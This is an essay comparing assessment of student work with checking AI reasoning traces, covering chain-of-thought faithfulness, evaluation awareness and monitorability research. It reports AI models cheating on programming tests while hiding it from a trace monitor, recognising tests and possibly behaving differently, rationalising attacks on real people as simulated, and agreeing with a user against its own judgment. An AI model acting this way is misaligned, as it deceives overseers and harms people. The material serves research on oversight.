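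*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that answer-only rewards made small models write more unfaithful steps on the way to correct answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that, as models that read both images and text were trained, the share of replies with a correct trace that matched the answer generally fell behind the share of correct answers. Both results fit the prediction that rewarding answers does not ensure the quality of the trace.

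### Scoring the trace as well

When the reward also depends on the trace, training pushes the model towards writing whatever the grader scores highly. This could improve faithfulness if the grader can recognise an accurate account of what produced the answer, but the reward will favour plausibility if the grader can judge only how the trace reads.

Han and colleagues ran a published scoring program, which rewards traces for their reasoning steps, on the outputs of four models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Outputs whose reasoning and answer agreed scored 0.63 on average, and outputs that contradicted themselves without explanation scored 0.67. The difference is small, and for two of the four models the consistent outputs scored higher. So a developer who used this score as a reward would give the model almost no incentive to be consistent.

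Even a reward aimed directly at faithfulness can fail to improve it. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning, measured by disturbing the trace and checking whether the model's choice changed. Neither faithfulness nor the rewarded quantity measurably improved. The paper suggests that a model can satisfy such a reward by depending on the presence of some text in the right place, whatever the text contains. Changing the random starting point also affected the results more than changing the reward did, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that the reward worked. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, raised both of their measures by rewarding them directly.

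Penalising a model for unwanted content in its reasoning traces can remove the content without removing the behaviour it would have revealed. A cleaner trace after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves better. Similarly, if a teacher takes marks off for admitting AI use and students stop admitting it, that is weak evidence that they have stopped using AI.

Developers can also score traces by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had done so while training some of its models, investigated the consequences, and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. In an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This is one reviewer's estimate, but it is more useful than a simple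 verdict of safe or unsafe. Disclosure matters because someone reading a trace cannot tell whether the model's training rewarded traces like it.

### Training the visible answer

Training can change a model's trace even when the developer leaves the trace out of the reward. Suppose training teaches a model to give polite, confident replies that never mention a user's postcode. The same network writes the trace, so the habit may carry over to it. If traces that avoid the postcode tend to lead to replies that avoid it, training will also make those traces more likely.

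This predicts that traces will gradually come to read like finished answers and omit the same things. The effect should be weaker than if the traces were scored directly, and it should depend on how much training rewards qualities of the reply other than correctness. Rewarding a correct number encourages omission less than rewarding a reply that people like.

In many current models, traces have evidently not taken on all the habits of visible replies. In Young's study of models with downloadable weights, when a model followed a wrong hint, words connected with the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer more than half the time. That gap would be much smaller if the habits had fully carried over. But this comparison can't show whether the traces would have disclosed even more without the training. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitorability "may be fragile" and recommend that developers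 consider how their decisions affect it, which would include decisions about training replies.

### Recognising a test

Assessment can also affect a record before anyone marks it, because the writer may know she is being assessed. A learner who keeps to the speed limit during her driving test shows that she can do it, but the examiner learns much less about how she will drive alone.

Safety tests of AI models have this problem because they are often meant to find out what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. An alignment evaluation, for example, checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it has an opportunity to misbehave. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

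Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and a model could wonder about this and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. The question is how much the suspicion changes its behaviour:

misbehaviour rate in tests = (share suspicious × rate when suspicious) + (share unsuspicious × rate when unsuspicious)

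Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of a developer's tests. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model always behaves well when it is suspicious, only the 40 tests (4%) in which it suspected nothing show how it behaves without suspicion. A model that misbehaved in 7% of such cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of a clean record. Apart from the 96% of tests in which the model was suspicious, these figures are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on how suspicion affects behaviour, which the test results alone don't reveal.

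Anthropic has tried to use models' activations to measure whether they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes the results. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found signs in Mythos 5.2's activations that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The calculation above needs that estimate. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and count different things, so they can't be combined into a trend.

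A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one. In earlier work on whether models would sabotage research, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to. Asking can draw a model's attention to clues it would otherwise ignore, so this doesn't show that models make the distinction unprompted. Still, removing the transcripts that mention a test would not necessarily leave only those in which the model was unaware of being tested.

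A trace that does mention a test can also mislead. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber-security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. "This is only a test" may therefore be a rationalisation, and a reader who accepts it would excuse behaviour that could also occur outside a test.

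Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations predict the same results in the test but different behaviour outside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

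### Traces that nobody grades

Campbell's law applies to measures with consequences, and this is the best reply to these worries. A pupil has no reason to make her scrap paper impressive if the teacher will never mark it. Test C was useful in 1990 because teachers in the district had stopped preparing pupils for it. Similarly, if training never rewards a model for how its trace reads, the trace may still contain information that would be missing from a graded one. This gives developers a good reason to keep traces out of the reward, and it makes a raw trace different from a reflective commentary that a student hands in for marks.

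Leaving a trace ungraded protects it only partly, because answer-only rewards can make it irrelevant and training on replies can still shape it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that two ordinary kinds of training, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models, can also increase a model's ability to control its trace. The study treats this ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since a model may never use it to hide anything. But the finding undermines the idea that a trace stays natural simply because nobody grades it.

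The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found a similar trend. According to the report, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

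Selecting traces also works much like grading them, even when developers don't reward them. A company might keep only the traces from an older model that read well and train a new model on them, or it might develop several versions of a model and release the one with the least alarming traces. That version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one whose traces reveal the least.

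## Supervision, questioning and retesting as independent checks

The researchers who found inflated scores on Test B had a second test that nobody was preparing pupils for. Universities that no longer trust essays need a similar check, based on evidence that could not have come from whatever produced the essay. Many are looking for one. *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report from the Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews standards in UK higher education, cites surveys that asked students whether AI had changed how their universities assessed them. In 2024, 32% said it had, and by 2026 the share had risen to 65%.

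Teachers can supervise the work, question students about what they handed in, or change the problem. Each check rules out a different explanation for good work.

### What each check rules out

A student who writes about Weimar in a supervised exam hall, without a phone or notes, can't have a model write the essay for her. She could still have memorised an essay that a model wrote the week before, so supervision works best when she doesn't know the question in advance. Supervised exams also need large rooms, which some universities struggle to find, and they limit a course to assessing what students can do in a few hours.

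Fleming and Harrison-Graves describe the University of Bath's approach as a "two lane model". Every assessment must either take place in a closed setting without AI or be designed on the assumption that students will use it. This ends bans on AI in unsupervised work, where a university can't tell who kept to the ban.

An oral examination about a submission, or viva, shows whether a student understands what she handed in. The examiner can ask why she gave the hyperinflation only one paragraph, and press her if the answer is vague. But a student can understand an essay she didn't write. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about computing courses, describes a student who had clearly used AI to write a program but could answer every question about it. The participant who raised the case felt the grade should be lower but couldn't say why. The others replied that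 it depended on the rules. If the course allowed AI, the student had used it well and deserved credit. If the course banned it, the student should be penalized for breaking the rule, regardless of the viva.

Vivas take a lot of staff time. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, cite an introductory computing course where 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute vivas, which took about 180 hours. Economics Network's *The use of oral assessments* describes 15-minute conversations with about 90 final-year students, which comes to more than 22 hours, not including the time needed to agree marks.

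A transfer task changes the problem, so a student can't succeed by repeating a prepared answer. She may have memorized that her program starts four helper processes, but she has to work out the answer when the examiner asks what would happen if the third one failed to start. Sarne and colleagues wanted questions like this, and the course staff removed any topic if students could answer questions about it from the assignment's instructions alone.

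Somebody has to keep writing new versions, because students can prepare for a changed problem once it circulates among them. A wrong answer can also be hard to interpret. The student may not understand her program, or she may understand it but not know how the operating system reports a failure, which only the new version required her to know.

### Written marks compared with questioned and supervised marks

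Students in a New York University course on managing AI products were submitting thoughtful project analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when their teachers questioned them in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, thought the gap between the written work and the spoken answers was too consistent to be explained by nerves. They replaced the final examination with an oral one conducted by an AI agent, and used it with classes of 36 and 37 students. At full price, a 30-minute examination costs about $3.40 per student, compared with about $25 for two human graders. Their account of the gap is based on their impressions from teaching, and they call the paper a field report rather than a controlled study.

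Sarne and colleagues report on a larger course on operating systems at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where students could use AI to write their programs. Each student then sat in a recorded room and had 16 minutes in total to type answers to three questions from an AI examiner about particular lines of their submitted code. One AI system marked the code without seeing the examination, and another marked the examination without direct access to the code. The course examined 247 students in 546 sittings, at an average cost of at most $1.37 each.

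Students' marks for their code had almost no correlation with their marks for explaining it (−0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), so a teacher who saw only a good program would have learned almost nothing about how well its author could explain it. The explanation marks did rise with students' average grades across their degrees (0.42), so they reflected something that other courses also reward.

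The correlation could also be low because most of the programs were about equally good, or because the AI marked code unreliably. Average grades may partly reflect skill at written explanation, which also raises marks in a typed examination. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared the AI's marks with those of human examiners. The gap between working code and understanding also predates generative AI. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain them.

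Researchers have also compared coursework with supervised examinations. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) describes two measures, a student's average homework mark minus their exam mark, and the correlation between homework and exam marks across a class. The correlation is more informative, because the difference in marks can be large just because the exam was harder for everybody, while a falling correlation means that homework is becoming a worse guide to who can do the work alone.

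*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses an extreme and widely publicised case, a class of 59. On the midterm, 54 students scored above 90, and 23 of them got 100. On the final, the same students scored from 0 to 95, 47 points lower on average. The correlation between midterm and final scores was 0.06, weaker than in at least 95% of simulated classes where nobody had help. This is good evidence that the two exams measured different things, but it doesn't identify who had help, since an honest student can also do badly on a final.

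*Argus* (2026) describes a program that scores homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2020, students whose homework had more of these signs did slightly better in examinations (a correlation of 0.16). In spring 2026, such students did worse, with correlations of about −0.52 on both midterms and −0.31 on the final. Students who are already struggling may turn to AI more often, so these figures can't show how much the AI use itself lowered their marks.

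*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026), by contrast, found almost no relationship (0.01) between students' reported use of AI on an assignment and their marks in an in-person quiz about it. Students may have misreported their use, but they also had a reason to use AI in ways that helped them learn, because the course allowed it and held regular quizzes on the assignments. In *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, Dickinson and Marshall report that a maths student saw an exam a few months away as a reason not to let AI do the assignment. A computing student whose module had only coursework felt no such pressure. If many students think like the maths student, a later check makes the coursework better evidence, but two students in a focus group can't show how many do.

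### Guidance on vivas, and the objections

The Office for Students published guidance in November 2026 because people in universities wanted to know how its rules applied to AI, according to its page on *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026). Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the guidance urges universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. The guidance also recommends vivas, presentations and performances. Rust points out that the regulator's accompanying report uses the word "traditional" only once and favours tasks modelled on real work, including some that use AI, if universities design them carefully.

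Universities also use vivas to investigate students they suspect of cheating. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, covers this in a *Casework note* on AI and misconduct. The university has to prove its case on the balance of probability. The student should know that the viva will focus on the content of her work. The university should give her a chance to explain how she prepared it, and may find it helpful to ask for notes or drafts. It should also consider whether a disability or a second language has made her writing look suspicious.

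The OIA adds that examiners should usually allow for how long ago the student finished the work. Forgetting makes a failed viva weaker evidence of misconduct. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of students who didn't write their essay fail a viva about it. If 10% of honest students also fail when the viva takes place within a week, failing multiplies the odds of misconduct by 9. If forgetting raises that 10% to 45% by the following term, failing only doubles the odds.

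A report to Irish universities and colleges proposes that the result of an oral check on authorship should take precedence over any written work, according to The Irish Times' *Students suspected of AI misuse to face in-person interviews under new recommendations* (2025). The decision would then depend heavily on one conversation, which may come months after the essay, and in which a student who understands the work can pass as its author without having written it.

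Times Higher Education's *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating* argues for questioning only some students, which would save time. If a department picked one student in ten at random after each of six essays, each student would have about a 47% chance of facing at least one viva. That might deter students from submitting work they can't explain, but nine essays in ten would go unchecked.

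Six days after the guidance appeared, Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do and said it would be a poor test of students' skills (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). A closed-book examination can't include the work of a history student who spends a month finding sources, weighing them and abandoning a bad argument. Messick would have called this omission construct underrepresentation. Ipeirotis and Rizakos preferred vivas to written examinations for the same reason, since open-ended questions about a project don't suit a timed exam without materials.

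Vivas can include those questions, but they may also measure confidence and fluency. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, argue that universities are starting to test speaking without teaching it. A student who has spent years debating in class has an advantage over an equally able student who hasn't. Examiners can choose not to mark polish, but students still have to speak to show what they know. At New York University, communication was one of five equally weighted criteria. Bar-Ilan's students typed their answers, so they didn't have to speak in public, but typing may disadvantage slow writers.

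Anxiety can make a student who understands her work look as if she doesn't. Sarne and colleagues therefore judge authorship separately from understanding, so that they don't mistake a nervous student who did her own work for an impostor. Practice would also help. One academic Wright and Ji consulted said that a single high-stakes viva "does our students a disservice", because the skill takes time to develop.

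Rust defends coursework on the grounds that assessment has more than one function. Writing an essay can teach the student something, even if the mark proves little. This is a good reason to keep essays, but it doesn't restore their value as evidence of what a student knows. A course can set the essay for learning and get its evidence elsewhere, or combine the two. The economics module split its marks equally between the conversation and written coursework, while Bar-Ilan gave 75% to the examination and 25% to the code.

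### Changing the input to a model

A transfer task is easier to run on a model than on a student, because a tester can give the model the same case again with one detail changed, and the model won't remember the first attempt. The tester chooses which detail to change based on the reason given in the trace. If the trace gives income as the reason for refusing a loan, it implies that the model would have approved the same applicant with a higher income, and a bank can test this by resubmitting the application with only the income changed.

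Suppose an applicant earns £24,000, has £6,000 of debt and wants to borrow £10,000. The model refuses. According to its trace, her debts are manageable and the rest of her file is fine, but her income is too low. The bank creates three altered files and runs each version 100 times, since the model may not always give the same answer. The table shows invented results for a model that decided on income and for one that decided on her postcode but wrote the same trace:

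| Version of the file | What the trace implies | Refusals if income decided | Refusals if postcode decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Refuse | 96 | 96 |
| Income raised to £40,000 | Approve | 8 | 91 |
| Debts cleared | Refuse | 94 | 95 |
| Different postcode | Refuse | 95 | 12 |

The unchanged file doesn't distinguish the two models, however often the bank runs it. Raising the income does, and so does changing the postcode.

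Testing each detail separately may not isolate a single reason. If a higher income and a different postcode each led to approval on its own, the model refused only because the applicant had both a low income and that postcode. Income would then be a real reason, but the trace would have left out the postcode. If neither change made a difference on its own, either detail might have been enough for a refusal, and the bank would have to change both at once to find out.

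The altered file also has to make sense. If the new income contradicts the payslips, the model may refuse because the mismatch suggests fraud. The test also covers only the alternatives someone thinks to try. A bank that raised the income but never changed the postcode could find that the higher income reversed the decision without discovering that the postcode mattered too.

Some traces can't fail because they predict nothing. For example, "Having weighed all the factors, I recommend refusal" fits any result in the table. A trace should also get little credit for predictions that most people would make without it, such as that a bank will be more willing to lend to someone who earns more. The fair comparison is between a reader who has seen both the trace and the answer and one who has seen only the answer.

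### Training a model to write predictive traces

Hase and Potts (2026) turned this comparison into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A second model, the simulator, reads a question and the first model's trace and answer, then predicts how the first model would answer a changed question. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone, and the method gives more weight to traces that change whether the prediction is right.

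In the main version, the original question contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. When a trace leads the simulator to the wrong prediction, the model rewrites the trace to disclose the hint's influence. It has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the correct prediction. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

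The training doesn't penalise following a hint. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and justified its answer by calling the offence minor. After training, the model wrote in its trace that her behaviour was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The trace had become more informative, but the final answer still told her she had done nothing wrong.

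Before training, the simulator caught 12% of the cases where a hint changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms in less than 3% of the other cases. Assuming a false alarm rate of 3% both times, a report of influence multiplied the odds that the hint mattered by 4 before training and by 29 after. The absence of a report also became useful evidence, since it now multiplies those odds by 0.13 instead of 0.91.

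To compare methods, Hase and Potts combine both kinds of error in one score:

score = √(share of influenced cases caught × share of uninfluenced cases correctly cleared)

A simulator that always reported influence would score 0, as would one that never did. On four sets of questions, training raised the score by 31 to 48 percentage points. The researchers also tried instructions alone, telling a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to reason exhaustively, to be faithful, or to write a trace that would pass the test, which they described to it. Training beat the best of these prompts by 25 points.

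The gains were much smaller in other conditions. When a hint argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the Qwen model's score rose only from 53 to 57, whereas it rose from 34 to 72 when a hint favoured an option. A second version of the training changed questions in more ordinary ways, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. This raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better traces. Training on hints also didn't carry over to these ordinary changes. A bank therefore couldn't assume that a model trained to mention professors' opinions would also mention postcodes.

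Grading traces can make them less trustworthy, but this method grades them by whether they match the model's behaviour, rather than by how they read. This is an improvement for the kinds of influence covered in training, but traces remain unchecked for other kinds. Training may also have changed how the model reaches its answers, so a new trace that mentions following a hint isn't a corrected account of what the model did before training.

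*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader use of the same idea. Developers usually train a model on one answer at a time, and the paper proposes scoring related answers together. For a trace, the developer would change the factor that the trace presents as decisive, then score the model 0 if its behaviour fits the trace and −1 if it doesn't. The paper offers no experimental evidence that this makes traces more faithful.

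The proposal has gaps, several of which the researchers discuss. A model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to be useful, so developers would still have to reward good answers. The paper also cites experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. If the loan model cites income but acts on the postcode, training could make it consistent by teaching it either to mention the postcode or to stop using it. Either change would raise the score, so the bank would need further tests to find out which had happened.

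### Asking the model to explain its trace

Asking a model whether income was really the reason it refused a loan is a weaker check than a viva. A viva works because the student has to answer without whatever helped her write the essay, whereas the model that answers the loan officer is the same one that wrote the trace. If it cited income because that is a respectable reason to refuse a loan, it will probably cite income again. Its earlier answer, and sometimes the trace, will also be in its input, so it can produce a matching explanation from them. Agreement between the trace and the new explanation is therefore weak evidence that income was the reason, just as agreement between an essay and drafts from the same source is weak evidence of the student's own reasoning.

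The answer can still be useful if it disagrees with the trace, because at least one must then be wrong or incomplete. It can also suggest what to test. If the answer mentions the postcode, the bank should try changing the postcode, even though the mention doesn't prove that it mattered.

Questions that ask for a prediction are better than questions that ask for reasons. The loan officer could ask in a new conversation, "Would you approve this application if she earned £40,000?" and then submit the altered file to check the answer. Models may have some ability to answer such questions. Hase and Potts cite a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own answers to particular questions more accurately than other models could. One of Hase and Potts's own most effective prompts told the model how they would test its trace, which suggests that a model can sometimes tell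 whether a hint decided its answer. In both studies, the researchers could compare what the model wrote with what it did.

### An argument for one trace

Kane's method of writing out every step behind a conclusion can combine these checks. In this example, the bank wants to defend the claim that the model refused the applicant because her income was too low and that nothing else in her file was needed for the refusal.

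The bank starts with the evidence of the trace, which gives income as the reason for the refusal. To infer the claim from the trace, the bank needs a warrant, a general rule that justifies the inference. Here the warrant is that when this model's trace gives income as the only reason for a refusal, income alone usually decided it.

The warrant needs backing from other cases. Suppose the bank tests 200 earlier refusals that the model attributed to income alone. Raising the income reverses 170 of them, and in 160 of those, no other change the bank tries reverses the decision. The warrant then held in 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%, as far as the bank's tests could show. Results for another model, or for mortgages instead of personal loans, would be much weaker backing.

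A rebuttal is a reason why the claim might be false even though the warrant usually holds. Each one calls for its own test:

| Rebuttal | Test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The text is a summary that left out another reason | Read the raw trace | It gives the same reason and no other |
| The model's decision on this file is largely random | Run the unchanged file 100 times | It refuses nearly every time |
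| The model would have refused her at any income | Raise the income and keep the file consistent | It now approves |
| Another detail was needed too | Change the postcode, debts, name and other details, one at a time | It still refuses |
| The model treats the altered files as a test | Mix realistic altered files in with ordinary applications | The results stay the same |
| Anyone could have predicted these results without the trace | Ask readers to predict them with and without the trace | Those who saw the trace do better |

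The last test concerns the value of the trace. Even if that test failed, the other results could show that income decided the case, but the bank would have learned this from the altered files rather than from what the model wrote.

The claim also doesn't cover how the model got from income to refusal. To claim that the model followed the calculation in its trace, the bank would have to alter a figure in the trace itself and see whether the decision changed. That claim could be false even if the claim about income were true.

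Suppose every test supports the claim except the one that changes the postcode, which turns most of the refusals into approvals. The claim is then false as worded. The bank can still defend a narrower claim, that the model would have approved the applicant if she had earned more, but a letter giving her income as the only reason for the refusal would be misleading.

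## Does the lesson from education carry over to models?

The bank needed several tests to defend one sentence about one refusal. A teacher who has seen essays and drafts lose their value might think most of that work unnecessary. Schools already know that written reasoning can look right and show very little, so why would anyone have trusted the trace? In steps, her argument is:

1. A record is evidence of a process only if it would probably have been different had the process been different.
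2. In education, records came to depend less on the process once students could produce them cheaply without it.
3. Language models can write reasoning text that does not describe how they reached the answer.
4. So a trace alone is weak evidence of how a model reasons.

The premise about education is logically unnecessary, because the conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 if it follows at all. Education only provides an example of a record that became weaker evidence while its text stayed the same. Premise 3 is also too weak to support the conclusion, because it is only the claim that models *can* write misleading text. If a model did so once in ten thousand traces, its traces would still be excellent evidence. The argument needs a premise about how often models write misleading text, and on which tasks.

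Premise 1 states the likelihood ratio in words and is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify the alternative process. For example, the model would have written a different line from "36 + 59 = 95" if it had added other numbers, but not if it had added 36 and 59 by another method.

### Cheap text and unwatched writing

Generative AI made essays easy for every student to produce, but it didn't weaken every essay as evidence of the student's reasoning. A good script from a supervised exam on an unseen question shows about as much as it would have ten years ago. The markers at Reading misjudged scripts from unsupervised online exams. Premise 2 should say that easy production weakened essays as evidence where teachers couldn't see how students wrote them.

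With that correction, the premise seems to favour models. A developer can log every token of a raw trace in order, along with the input that led to it, which is more than any invigilator knows about an exam script. If the only risk were that someone else wrote the record, a raw trace would be very good evidence.

But watching someone write doesn't reveal what she is thinking. The pupil who knew that 12 × 12 is 144, and wrote out a longer method because her teacher wanted one, could have done so in front of an invigilator. Supervision stops pupils from handing in someone else's work, but the usual fault in a model's trace is that it justifies an answer the model reached some other way. The older research on people who sincerely misreport their reasons, such as the shoppers choosing stockings, is therefore a closer parallel than the recent trouble with unsupervised coursework.

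An essay used to be good evidence that a student had learned the subject, because most students had no easier way to produce one. Chatbots gave them an easier way. Similarly, a trace is good evidence of a calculation when the model can't get the answer without writing the calculation down. It is weaker evidence if a more capable model can do in its activations what an older model had to write.

### Tasks that need the text

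Premise 3 is clearly true of easy questions. But when a question is too hard to answer without writing, the text is part of the reasoning as well as a description of it. Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the combination of this and people's ability to read the text.

Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of a model's reasoning has to appear in its trace when a task is hard. They allow that the trace might contain only harmless steps while the incriminating ones stay in the activations. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) goes too far when it describes difficulty as forcing models to reveal their reasoning.

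They also distinguish a model's need to write from its propensity to write. A model that could have found the double-payment fault without writing anything may still describe its search. Hint tests mostly measure this propensity, which a change in training could remove. The need lasts as long as the task is too hard to do without writing.

The need to write out reasoning gives less protection as models become able to do more without writing, and that ability increased sharply in 2026. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writing no steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

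*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks, including puzzles, to estimate the difficulty, measured in minutes, at which Astra succeeds half the time without writing out its reasoning. The result was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra solved so much of the test set that the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be ahead of the same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

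Rebuilding a payment system over several days still takes many more dependent steps than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so the objection to premise 3 holds for such work. But it gives little protection against short decisions made along the way, because a person could take only a few seconds to recognise that a question tests a dangerous skill and decide to get it wrong.

Although Astra can skip steps, it may well still write out ones it doesn't need when it is free to. But OpenAI's own tests also found that the model's traces had become less useful. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the document OpenAI published with the model, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

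### Prediction without a mechanism

The conclusion, premise 4, is about how a model reasons, but a reader may instead want to know what the model will do. Korbak and colleagues list phrases that researchers have found in the traces of misbehaving models, including "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Anyone who reads the second phrase should stop the payment, whether or not the phrase describes the computation behind the transfer. If models that write it usually go on to send the money, and other models rarely do, the phrase is strong evidence that a transfer is about to happen.

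OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports monitoring reasoning traces for misbehaviour, which it says can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), adds that this advantage may not hold under different training methods or even in larger models.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful account of why traces only sometimes predict behaviour. Training shapes a trace to help produce an answer that earns a high reward, but a monitor uses the trace to predict something about that answer. The trace will help the monitor only if training for reward happened to preserve the information she needs, in a form she can read.

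The researchers measure how much a trace reveals about the answer beyond what the question already implies. Leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, the calculation is:

information in a trace = log (probability of the answer after this trace ÷ average probability of that answer after all the model's traces for the question)

Suppose a model writes four traces about one loan application, and the probability of refusal after each is 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first trace makes refusal 1.8 times as likely as it is on average. If the probability were 0.9 after all four, the ratio would be 1, and the traces would add no information about the answer beyond what the application already implied. They might still describe truthfully why the model refused, so a trace can carry information about the model's reasoning without helping to predict its answer.

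Anwar and colleagues then used this measure as a reward in training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to pass the visible tests in programming exercises, often with programs that failed further tests, and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its traces. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so a flagged solution was, if anything, less likely to be cheating. After training with the new reward, the monitor flagged 37.4% and 3.9%, respectively. A flag now raised the odds that a solution was cheating nearly tenfold, but the absence of a flag lowered them by only about a third.

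Longer traces don't explain the gain, because a model trained only to write traces of about the same length reached 3.9%. A model can also score well on this measure by inventing a private code, so the researchers penalised the model for changing which answers followed a given trace. Without that penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but also flagged 20.1% of the other solutions, so a flag multiplied the odds that a solution was cheating by less than 3.

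The training could improve the measure either by getting the model to disclose what it was already doing or by changing its reasoning and behaviour. Both would help a monitor, but someone investigating how the original model reached its answers would learn nothing if the training had changed the reasoning.

So premise 4 needs narrowing. If a model could have reached its answer without writing out its reasoning, the trace alone is weak evidence of what influenced the answer, unless someone has tested that model on that kind of influence. The trace may still be strong evidence of what the model will do next.

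### How students and models differ

Published comparisons between models and people rarely involve students, though Anthropic's example of the student with the note before the exam does. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues compare traces with the reasons people gave in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, and mention patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. When the hemisphere without language started an action, the one with language explained it without access to the cause. Barez and colleagues call parts of this comparison speculative, and they don't claim that models think like people. The comparisons with coursework, drafts and vivas have less support. They come from setting research on assessment beside research on models, and each holds only as far as the two cases are alike.

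Someone else may have written a student's work, but a model writes its own trace. This counts in favour of raw traces, because the reader doesn't have to wonder who wrote them. But it also removes a check, because a viva can reveal that a student had a helper, and a model has no separate helper to detect.

A model's trace is easier to check than any student's account of her own thinking, for people who can run tests on the model. They can give it the same choice hundreds of times with the options in every order, rewrite its reasons halfway through and examine its activations. Most customers can't run these tests, and the results may not hold for the next version of the model.

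Teachers also know that students usually want a good mark for less work, so they can guess when a record is likely to be false and in which direction. Few students would falsely confess to using AI, for example, so a confession is more believable than a denial. A model's trace reflects what its training rewarded, and most readers don't know what that was, so they have less idea which errors to expect.

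The same difference can make a trace reveal more than a student's commentary. Korbak and colleagues point out that training may penalise signs of bad intent in a model's answers while leaving its trace unscored, so the trace can contain intentions that the answer doesn't. A student who knows that a marker will read her notes is unlikely to write down a plan to cheat. But Pavel Izmailov, who helped build Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces.

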